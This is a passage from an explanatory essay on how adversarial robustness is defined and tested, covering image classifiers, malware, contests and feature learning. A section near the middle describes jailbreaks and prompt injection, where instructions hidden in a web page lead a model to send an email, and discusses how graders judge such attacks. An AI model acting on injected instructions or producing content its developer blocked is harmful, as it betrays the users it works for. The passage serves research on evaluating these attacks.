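The obvious remedy is to let the radius depend on how far each input is from the nearest input of another class. The workshop paper illustrates the need for this with four points in a plane. The two classes are at heights 0.9 and 1.1 on the left, and at 0.9 and 2 on the right. A classifier with its boundary at height 1 passes the fixed-radius test at any radius below 0.1, which is the most the left side allows. On the right, however, the boundary is only 0.1 above the lower point, even though the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away.

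Chowdhury and Urner's rule would catch this. For an input $x$ with label $y$, let $\rho(x)$ be the distance to the closest example in the dataset with a different label. The classifier must give the answer $y$ throughout a ball of radius

$$
c \cdot \rho(x), \qquad c \le \tfrac{1}{2}.
$$

The lower point on the right gets a radius of up to 0.55, so the flat boundary fails there. Balls around differently labeled examples cannot overlap. If two such examples are a distance $d$ apart, neither has a $\rho$ larger than $d$, so neither ball reaches past the midpoint.

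Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace balls with regions that depend on the data distribution. Around each input $x$ that the distribution can produce, they require the same answer for every $x'$ that is closer to $x$ than to any possible input whose most probable label is different. A classifier that gives each $x'$ the label of the nearest possible input meets this requirement without losing accuracy. They prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on a set of regions that contains all of theirs and is strictly larger around every input. They also prove that some simple learning methods approach this combination of accuracy and robustness as the dataset grows. One is nearest-neighbor voting, provided the number of neighbors grows faster than the logarithm of the dataset's size.

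This removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy, but only by making the nearest data point the oracle. The regions can be unbounded, so pure noise also gets the label of the closest digit or animal. The pineapple that Tramèr and colleagues pasted over a goldfinch is a harder case. If the data distribution can't produce the edited picture, its nearest neighbor may well be the original photograph, and the rule then marks "pineapple" as wrong and requires "goldfinch", which is an invariance error.

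Chowdhury and Urner's rule has the same weakness, and the earlier MNIST figures show how serious it can be. With the 1s left out, the closest pair of digits from different classes is 0.76 apart under $\ell_\infty$, and no pair can be more than 1 apart. With $c = 1/2$, each remaining digit therefore gets nearly the same radius, between 0.38 and 0.5. Almost all of that range is at or above 0.4, the radius at which people gave 88% of handmade digits a new label. The closest example in a dataset gives only an upper bound on the label-change distance, because an attacker can make images that the dataset lacks. A smaller $c$ would be safer, but finding out how small it must be would require asking people.

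*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also attributes the trade-off to a faulty definition, one that requires the model's answer to stay constant near each input. It proposes instead that the model's output should vary with the input as the correct output does. That is the right ideal, but it again requires knowing how the correct output varies.

### Changes that preserve content or function

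For malware, Goodfellow suggests replacing norm limits with a rule that allows code changes of any size as long as the program still does the same thing, which a sandbox can check. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this is much closer to what malware authors do. They criticize two defenses that let the attacker alter only a few of the features a detector uses, since malware authors care about those features only when they hinder the attack.

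The rule can expose failures that testing within a norm ball misses. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of MNIST digits, and the accuracy of the best defense of the time, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, fell to 0%. The changes were so large that any norm ball containing them would also have contained digits of other classes, so testing within a ball small enough to exclude those digits could not have revealed the problem.

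The rule can't find invariance errors, because a change that preserves the content also preserves the label. If someone adds a harmful function to a harmless program and the detector still calls it harmless, the rule doesn't permit the change, since the program now does something new. Starting from known malware doesn't necessarily help, because function-preserving changes lead only to programs that do the same harm as one already in the collection. Requiring only that the program do *some* harm, with no starting program, removes this limitation. The sandbox then has to recognize harm in general, which is harder than comparing a program's behavior before and after a change.

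A 2021 contest had the same restriction, even though its name described the attacks on ImageNet as unrestricted. According to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), which describes the winning entry, human referees gave an image zero if its meaning had changed. The 1,559 teams therefore had no reason to look for invariance errors.

### Any input that people agree on

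*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker could submit any picture, without starting from a given image or keeping to a list of permitted changes. The attacker won if every human judge called the picture one thing and the classifier confidently called it the other.

The rules specified the remaining points in unusual detail. At least three people judged each picture, which was rejected if any of them was doubtful. A defender who found a picture ambiguous could appeal. The object had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. Classifiers could abstain on any attack image, but had to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without a mistake. Attackers had full access to the classifier. A single confident mistake eliminated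 a classifier, and the first to last 90 days without one would win half the prize money.

These rules treat both kinds of error alike because they ignore where an image came from. They exclude images that people find ambiguous, so confidently labeling random noise a bicycle doesn't count as an error. They also make each attack expensive, so Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten submissions a day. For comparison, the human study in *SCOOTER* collected between three and four ratings per image for about 10,000 images.

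The contest was to begin once a classifier had withstood a warm-up of three fixed attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that scored 100% on ordinary pictures and against all three attacks. Each score covers only the 80% of pictures on which the classifier was most confident. According to the contest's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of that notice collected by Ecosyste.ms dates it to April 2020. As of July 2024, the repository had not changed since September 2020, and the full contest seems never to have opened.

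The warm-up result is weak evidence on the question the contest was meant to answer. Brown and colleagues had expected entries tailored to the three attacks, and had themselves built a trivial defense that stopped two of the attacks without improving the classifier.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defense papers that used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes undetectable and found none. Attackers might prefer a subtle change, but they can make an obvious one if that fails.

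In their best-known example, someone slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone who wants the car to miss the sign can instead knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also propose checking any set of rules against what they call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defense they reviewed is vulnerable to this attack, and many are more vulnerable than an undefended classifier because robust training lowered their accuracy on ordinary inputs. There should be a strong reason for calling a defense more secure if it makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

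Goodfellow, who is one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the choice between two classifiers should depend on how often attackers will turn up. Suppose an undefended classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 0% of attacks, and a defended one on 90% and 50%. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defended classifier is better when

$$
0.90(1-p) + 0.50p > 0.95(1-p),
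$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 9%. For one ImageNet defense, the break-even share was 7.1%. This is a sensible way to weigh the loss of accuracy, but it requires accuracy against the attacks that people will really use. The 7.1% assumes that attackers will keep to a norm ball, which is the assumption Gilmer and colleagues dispute.

They do allow exceptions. An earlier paper on spam also limited the number of changes, but gave a realistic reason. Requiring changes to be small is reasonable when each change has a downside for the attacker.

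The case for norm balls is that they make research possible, because the test is easy to automate and two laboratories that use the same radius can compare their results. Goodfellow calls the norm ball the fruit fly of the field, useful because it is simple but still difficult. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that researchers may study robustness to measure progress in machine learning, with no attacker in mind. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and note that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

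Passing the robustness test is necessary for a classifier to be perfect only when the radius is small enough that no perturbation within it changes the oracle's label. At a radius like 0.4 on MNIST, even a perfect classifier would fail the test on most digits.

Progress on the simple problem also may not carry over to others. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best solutions train directly on the score and don't seem to generalize to other kinds of attack, as the altered backgrounds showed. I find their argument convincing for security but much less so for basic research, where using the norm ball requires only a defensible radius and modest claims.

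### Attacks on language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly stopped using the norm ball. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. Rando and colleagues point out that a distance limit makes no sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful response is unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no starting input to stay close to. With an image classifier, the correct answer depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack.

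Without the limit, any input that leads to harmful text counts, so an attacker can succeed by supplying the text and asking the model to repeat it. Like swapping one digit for another that the classifier already misreads, this meets the definition without showing anything new about the model.

The labeler has changed as well. The oracle now has to judge the model's response, which can be any text at all, and "harmful" has no formal definition. People are the obvious judges, but a layperson can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, so some responses have no reliable label. Researchers at first searched the response for particular phrases. Most now use another language model as a grader, and Rando and colleagues describe three faults in this practice:

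- Graders fall short of human judgment. Many count any response that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless.
- An attacker may be able to fool the grader too.
- A defense can share the grader's blind spots, which makes it look better than it is.

To illustrate the last fault, suppose 1,000 attempts produce 100 harmful responses, and the grader detects 80 of them. A developer then adds a filter that resembles the grader and blocks the same 80. The grader now detects none, but 20 harmful responses still get through.

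Counting harmless responses as harmful matters most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and a grader catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless responses. It flags 585 responses in total, of which only about 15% are real successes. People could remove the false ones by reading those 585 responses, but they would have to read the other 9,415 to find the 10 successes that the grader missed.

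Some attacks on language models have a clearer test. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. If the attacker wants the model to send an email, a program can check whether the model sent it. Rando and colleagues cite a test environment that measures success this way, though adding new tasks to it takes a lot of work.

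They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrow, well-defined problems, like the one the norm ball once provided for images. They also report the opposing view that researchers could easily invent such problems for language models, for instance by limiting an attack to a few altered sentences. On this view, researchers have chosen to face real attackers instead. Such a limit would make attacks easier to compare, but it does not supply a label for the result, as a safe radius around a labeled image does, so someone still has to read the response.

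## What robustness shows about learning the intended concept

Some researchers care about robustness even when they have no attacker in mind. They treat it as a sign that a model has learned the concept its developers intended, and not some other pattern that happens to fit the data. For a classifier $f$, the argument goes like this:

1. $f$ labels the test inputs correctly.
2. Small changes to those inputs don't change its answer.
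3. The same changes don't change the oracle's label.
4. Therefore $f$ uses the features that the oracle uses.

Statements 1 to 3 prove that $f$ and the oracle agree everywhere inside the norm balls, but not that they agree elsewhere or for the same reason. Suppose a network is trained to recognize cows on data where every cow stands in a pasture and no other object does. If it learns to recognize pastures instead, it still labels every test photograph correctly, and its answers are stable because faint noise doesn't change whether a picture shows a pasture. It fails on a cow on a beach, but that picture is far outside every ball.

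Robustness does rule out reliance on features that a small change can reverse. How much this tells us depends on which other explanations were plausible. Suppose that before testing a network for robustness, we think there is a 40% chance that it recognizes cows by their shape, a 20% chance that it uses the pasture, and a 40% chance that it uses some faint texture that an attacker can easily reverse. If the network passes, we can discard the texture, and the chance that it uses shape rises to 67%. That is evidence for the intended concept. But shape is still twice as likely as pasture, just as it was before the test, because a network using either one would pass.

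### When two features always agree

More data doesn't help if the two features always agree in it. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for strings of bits in which the first two bits always match and the others are random. A coin toss decides whether the oracle labels every string by its first bit ($O_1$) or its second ($O_2$). The training examples look the same either way, so a learner can reach zero ordinary error without finding out which bit matters.

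Now take any classifier $f$ and any input $x$ from this data, and flip the first bit. $O_1$ and $O_2$ give the result different labels, and $f$ can match only one of them. An attacker who may flip one bit can therefore make $f$ disagree with at least one of the two oracles, whatever $x$ is. In terms of error-region risk at radius 1,

$$
\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_1(f, O_1) + \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_1(f, O_2) \ge 1.
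$$

The risk averaged over the coin toss is at least 1/2, no matter how many examples the learner has seen. A classifier that hedges by answering 1 only when both bits are 1 does even worse, with a risk of 1 against either oracle.

Statement 3 is false in this example because one flip can change the correct label, but repeating the bits makes it true. Suppose the data contain three copies of each of the two bits, and the oracle takes the majority of the three copies it reads, as Gourdeau and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper. One flip can't change the majority of three matching copies, so the oracle has a perfect robust score at radius 1, and so does a classifier that takes the majority of the other bit's copies. But flipping two of the oracle's copies changes the correct label without changing the classifier's answer.

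Gourdeau and colleagues extend the negative result to almost every learning task. They call a set of possible oracles *trivial* if it contains at most two functions and these disagree on every input, so a single labeled example identifies the right one. For any other set, no learner can guarantee a low error-region risk against one-bit changes under every data distribution if the number of examples may grow only polynomially with the number of bits and the required accuracy and confidence.

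The proof starts from two possible oracles that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, some step must go from an input $z$ where the oracles agree to a neighbor where they disagree. The proof chooses a distribution whose inputs almost always match $z$ in every bit that matters. Suppose there are two such bits, and each differs from $z$ once in a billion inputs. A million examples then have a 99.8% chance of containing no difference, in which case the learner can't tell from them which oracle is right. An attacker still needs to flip only one bit of almost any input to reach a point where the oracles disagree.

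This is a worst case, and Gourdeau later describes the distribution as badly behaved and quite unnatural. But if inputs one flip apart always have similar probabilities, one feature can't duplicate another. Monotone conjunctions, which are rules that require every feature on a list, are then learnable as long as the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of bits.

Conjunctions, which label an input "yes" only if it has every feature on a list, are not efficiently learnable against stronger attackers, even from uniformly random inputs. For example, take two lists of 20 features with none in common. There is an 83% chance that both lists label every one of 100,000 random inputs "no", in which case the examples don't distinguish them. Yet for more than half of all inputs, an attacker who can flip ten features can satisfy one list and not the other.

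The theorem is also about giving the right answer, which is harder than giving a stable one. Gourdeau notes that learning guarantees exist for every distribution under the constant-in-the-ball test, which applies the starting input's label throughout the ball. So a classifier can have enough data to learn to keep its answer the same throughout a ball but not enough to learn the correct answer there.

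Gourdeau also describes a case in which the stricter demand seems unfair. If one feature is an exact copy of another, an input in which they differ may be meaningless. This is plausible for a form that records the same height twice, and the oracle could give the no-label answer when the two heights differ. It is much less plausible for a cow on a beach, because anyone can label it.

When the data fit more than one concept, asking the oracle for more labels can identify the intended one. In the example with two matching bits, the learner only needs to ask for the label of one input that starts with 0 and 1. For a monotone conjunction over 100 features, 100 questions are enough. The learner starts with every feature present, removes them one at a time, and asks each time whether the label changes.

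Queries around the training inputs help only if they cover a large enough area. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) lets the learner check whether $f$ and the oracle agree everywhere within a given radius of a training input and, if they don't, see a point where they disagree. Robust learning for every distribution becomes possible if this radius equals the attacker's, but remains impossible for a wide variety of tasks if it is smaller, however many checks the learner makes.

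### Predictive features that are too fragile

The case for robustness as evidence rests largely on the fragile patterns that ordinary training picks up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to such patterns. They define a *feature* as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\Delta$:

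$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{useful:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot g(x)\,\big] > 0, \\
\text{robustly useful:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot g(x + \Delta)\Big] > 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. It predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but small changes to those inputs can cancel or reverse the correlation.

To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class, and used the new class as its label. A picture of a dog with a faint speckle might then be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. People could see nothing in the pictures that matched the new labels, so the network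 must have learned from the speckle, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs of cats.

In one version they chose the new classes at random, so the visible content was uninformative. In another they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every altered dog "cat", so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify ordinary test images. Networks could learn the fragile features even under the fixed rule.

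They also tried removing the fragile features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same values for both. This was meant to keep the features the robust network uses and make all others uninformative. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness.

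These experiments change how to interpret a sensitivity error. The network has learned a pattern that does predict "cat" in the data, the speckle, but its answer is still wrong because people decide what counts as a cat and they don't use the speckle. Robustness tests are good at catching this kind of mismatch between the features a network uses and the ones people use.

However, a network can fail the test without relying on a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, so a network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases *adversarial bugs* and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A network could therefore rely on the intended features and still fail near some inputs.

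### Predictive features that are too stable

Robust training discourages fragile features, but the features that remain can be too insensitive. One network had 87% certified accuracy at a radius where people give most redrawn digits a new label. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it must use *overly robust* features, which predict the labels of ordinary digits but don't respond to changes that matter to people.

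Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects it, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can't cross 0.5. But the number is presumably a poor guide to whether people would read an arbitrary drawing as an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centered, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large version of MNIST might never contain the redrawn digits from the human study. A network can therefore be far too stable without making any extra mistakes on the data.

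Their theoretical model of this is the task described earlier, in which the oracle reads the sign of $x_1 = \pm 1/2$ and $f$ reads the sign of $x_2 = \pm 1$. The two signs match with probability

$$
\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big).
$$

In the real world, $k$ might be 100, and the signs match only 50.5% of the time. Preparing the dataset removes unusual inputs, which lowers $k$ to $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the signs match 95.5% of the time, so a nearly useless feature becomes a good predictor. At radius 0.99, $f$ therefore keeps an accuracy of about 95%, even though an attacker can make it disagree with the oracle on every input.

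The paper gives the robust accuracy of $f$ as at least $1 - \alpha/2$, here 95%, but this leaves out the small share $\delta$ of examples that have wrong labels in the model. With those included, the accuracy is

$$
\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - 2\delta}{2(1 + \alpha)},
$$

which reaches the stated bound only if $\delta \le \alpha^2/2$, or 0.5% in this case. With 1% wrong labels it is 94.5%, so the omission makes little practical difference.

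The model also contains fragile features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a variance of 1.1 and an average of 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other. Each is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 83% of the time. The table compares three classifiers on this data, ignoring wrong labels.

| What the classifier reads | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.05 | At 0.4 | At 0.99 |
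|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, like the oracle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| $x_2$ | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sum of the fragile features | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At radii 0.05 and 0.4, the robustness test detects the classifier that relies on fragile features. It doesn't detect that the classifier reading $x_2$ has missed the concept, because that classifier's score doesn't drop under attack. At 0.99, the only classifier that has learned the concept scores zero, so passing the test at that radius is evidence against having learned it.

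Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier for this data is fragile, but this doesn't follow from their data model. Apart from random labeling mistakes, the label depends only on $x_1$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ therefore has the best possible accuracy, and it withstands any change smaller than 1/2. The claim requires a further assumption, such as that $x_1$ is hard to learn, which they mention as an alternative.

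### What robust networks respond to

At the smaller radii usual for photographs, there is good evidence that robust networks come closer to human perception than ordinary ones. Some of this evidence comes from the 2023 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues mentioned earlier, which tested how people respond to changes that alter a network's answer. Changes based on ordinary networks had little effect on people, while changes based on robust networks could move their answers toward a category chosen in advance.

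This would be hard to explain if robust networks had nothing in common with human vision. If a network recognized only pastures, an attacker could not use it to work out how to make people see a cow.

Jacobsen and colleagues made images that have different correct labels but get nearly equal class scores from ordinary networks. Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that such images are hard to find for robust networks. The scores of a robust network therefore seem to carry more of the information people use to tell classes apart.

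But Gaziv and colleagues used changes designed to alter a network's answer, so their experiments can't reveal cases in which people change their answer and the network doesn't. A robust network may respond to many of the features people use and still ignore others.

Feather and colleagues, also in 2023, generated images that produced nearly the same values at a given layer of a network as a natural image did, and asked people what the generated images showed. When they matched the values at late layers, people often couldn't recognize anything. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the images easier to recognize, but people still recognized them less often than the networks did.

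If a network responds to a meaningless pattern as it does to a cow, it has missed something that people need in order to see a cow. Images that nobody can recognize are therefore relevant to whether a network has learned the concept, even though they aren't invariance errors under Tramèr and colleagues' definition.

### Final answers and hidden layers

The result for class scores is compatible with the invariance errors that robust networks made on MNIST, because robust training constrains a network's final answer near each training input but implies very little about its internal values.

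Suppose a hidden layer stores both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the last step of the network outputs the sign of $x_2$. Two inputs with different correct labels always have different values of $x_1$, so their hidden-layer values never match. A search for such matches would find no fault in the hidden layer, even though the network's output ignores $x_1$.

Jacobsen and colleagues found this kind of fault in their reversible network after training it on a version of the two-spheres task with radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points in certain directions from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. They then trained another classifier on the values that the network had computed but not used for its answer. That classifier did not have the same weakness in those directions, so the information missing from the answer was still inside the network.

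They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label. Once a few features do this well, using the rest barely lowers the loss. To fix this, they train an extra classifier to predict the class from the unused values, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This moves information about the class from the unused values into the scores. They report that the method works well in practice.

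Even this remedy can't reveal which of two bits the oracle reads if the bits always match in the data. Suppose the oracle reads the first bit, the network's score is the second bit, and the network's unused value records whether the two differ. The unused value is then the same for every input in the data, so it contains no information about the class, leaving nothing for the remedy to correct. If an attacker flips the first bit of every input, the correct label changes but the score doesn't, so the score is always the opposite of the correct label.

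The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the attack, the scores keep all their information about the label. This example satisfies those assumptions, and the scores do keep the information. The classifier's answers are still wrong, which is possible because a score that is always wrong is just as informative as one that is always right.

### Adding what the data leave out

*Data augmentation* supplies some of the missing information by adding altered copies of the training inputs with the same labels. In the model of Tramèr and colleagues, developers could randomize every feature except $x_1$. The classifier that uses $x_2$ would then be right only half the time, and $x_1$ would be the only good predictor left. To do this, the developers must already know that the other features don't affect the oracle's label.

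For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues used the fact that a slight shift or rotation doesn't turn one digit into another. Their attack tried ten random combinations of shift and rotation on each training digit, searched for a damaging pixel change within a set radius for each combination, and kept the worst result. They trained networks against this attack at radii from 0 to 0.4.

The researchers expected augmentation with shifts and rotations to make large radii hard to achieve, because the attack resembles the process they had used to redraw digits. To be robust at a large radius, a network would have to keep the old label on pictures that people read as something else. Robust accuracy did fall as the radius grew, so augmentation exposed a conflict between robustness and the oracle's labels that the original data had hidden. Without the shifts and rotations, a network trained at 0.4 had scored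 90% under attack at that radius, far more than the oracle could.

On redrawn digits at radius 0.4, networks trained with shifts and rotations also agreed with people's new labels more often than networks trained without them. But the ones trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network. The augmentation trained the networks to ignore position and angle, while the rest of the training still required them to keep the old label on some digits that people read differently.

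### Testing in both directions

A test of whether a classifier has learned a concept has to include changes that should alter its answer as well as changes that shouldn't. For medium-sized changes to photographs, Addepalli and colleagues set the goal that a network should keep its answer when the oracle's label stays the same and switch to the new label when the oracle's label changes. They set no goal for images that people can't label.

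But because new labels are expensive, they evaluate only accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to attacks. Neither measures whether the network changes its prediction when the correct label changes.

A two-sided test would report both rates, starting from inputs that the classifier labels correctly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stay rate} &= \Pr\big[f(x^*) = O(x^*) \;\big|\; O(x^*) = O(x)\big], \\
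\text{switch rate} &= \Pr\big[f(x^*) = O(x^*) \;\big|\; O(x^*) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

A perfect classifier scores 100% on both rates, while a constant classifier has a stay rate of 100% and a switch rate of 0%. In the earlier MNIST results at radius 0.3, the adversarially trained network has a stay rate of about 92% and a switch rate of 0%, and the undefended network has a stay rate of 0% and a switch rate of 33%. These stay rates are approximate because nobody relabeled the attacked digits used to calculate them. Averaging the two rates would put the adversarially trained network well ahead and hide that it followed none of the label changes.

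Monotone conjunctions have a simple and complete two-sided test. Suppose the oracle and the classifier each have a list drawn from 100 features, and each labels an input positive when it has every feature on its list. The tester starts with an input that has all 100 features, removes each one in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and compares the two labels each time. If only the classifier's label changes, the classifier relies on a feature that doesn't matter, which is a sensitivity error. If only the oracle's label changes, the classifier ignores a feature that does matter, which is an invariance error. If the labels agree after each of the 100 removals, the lists are identical, and the classifier is right on all $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

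This works because we know what form the rule takes and what its features are. For photographs we know neither, so researchers must guess which features might stand in for the intended one and make pictures that separate them, such as a cow on a beach or an empty pasture. Suppose ten features, one of which is the cow, always occur together in the data, and only the cow matters. Removing one feature at a time would catch a classifier that depends on any single wrong feature. But a classifier that requires the cow and at least one of the other nine features would pass all ten tests and still miss a cow with none of them. Single removals cover only ten of the 1,022 combinations in which some features are present and others are absent.

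The MNIST and CIFAR-10 studies showed that the way researchers find the changed images also limits which errors they can detect. A two-sided test therefore needs one search for changes that alter the network's answer and another for changes that alter people's answers. People should label all the resulting images, including those on which the network's answer stayed the same, and should be able to say that they can't tell.

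For text, Tramèr and colleagues point to a method by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. This produces inputs with a different correct label, and it doesn't use a model to find them.
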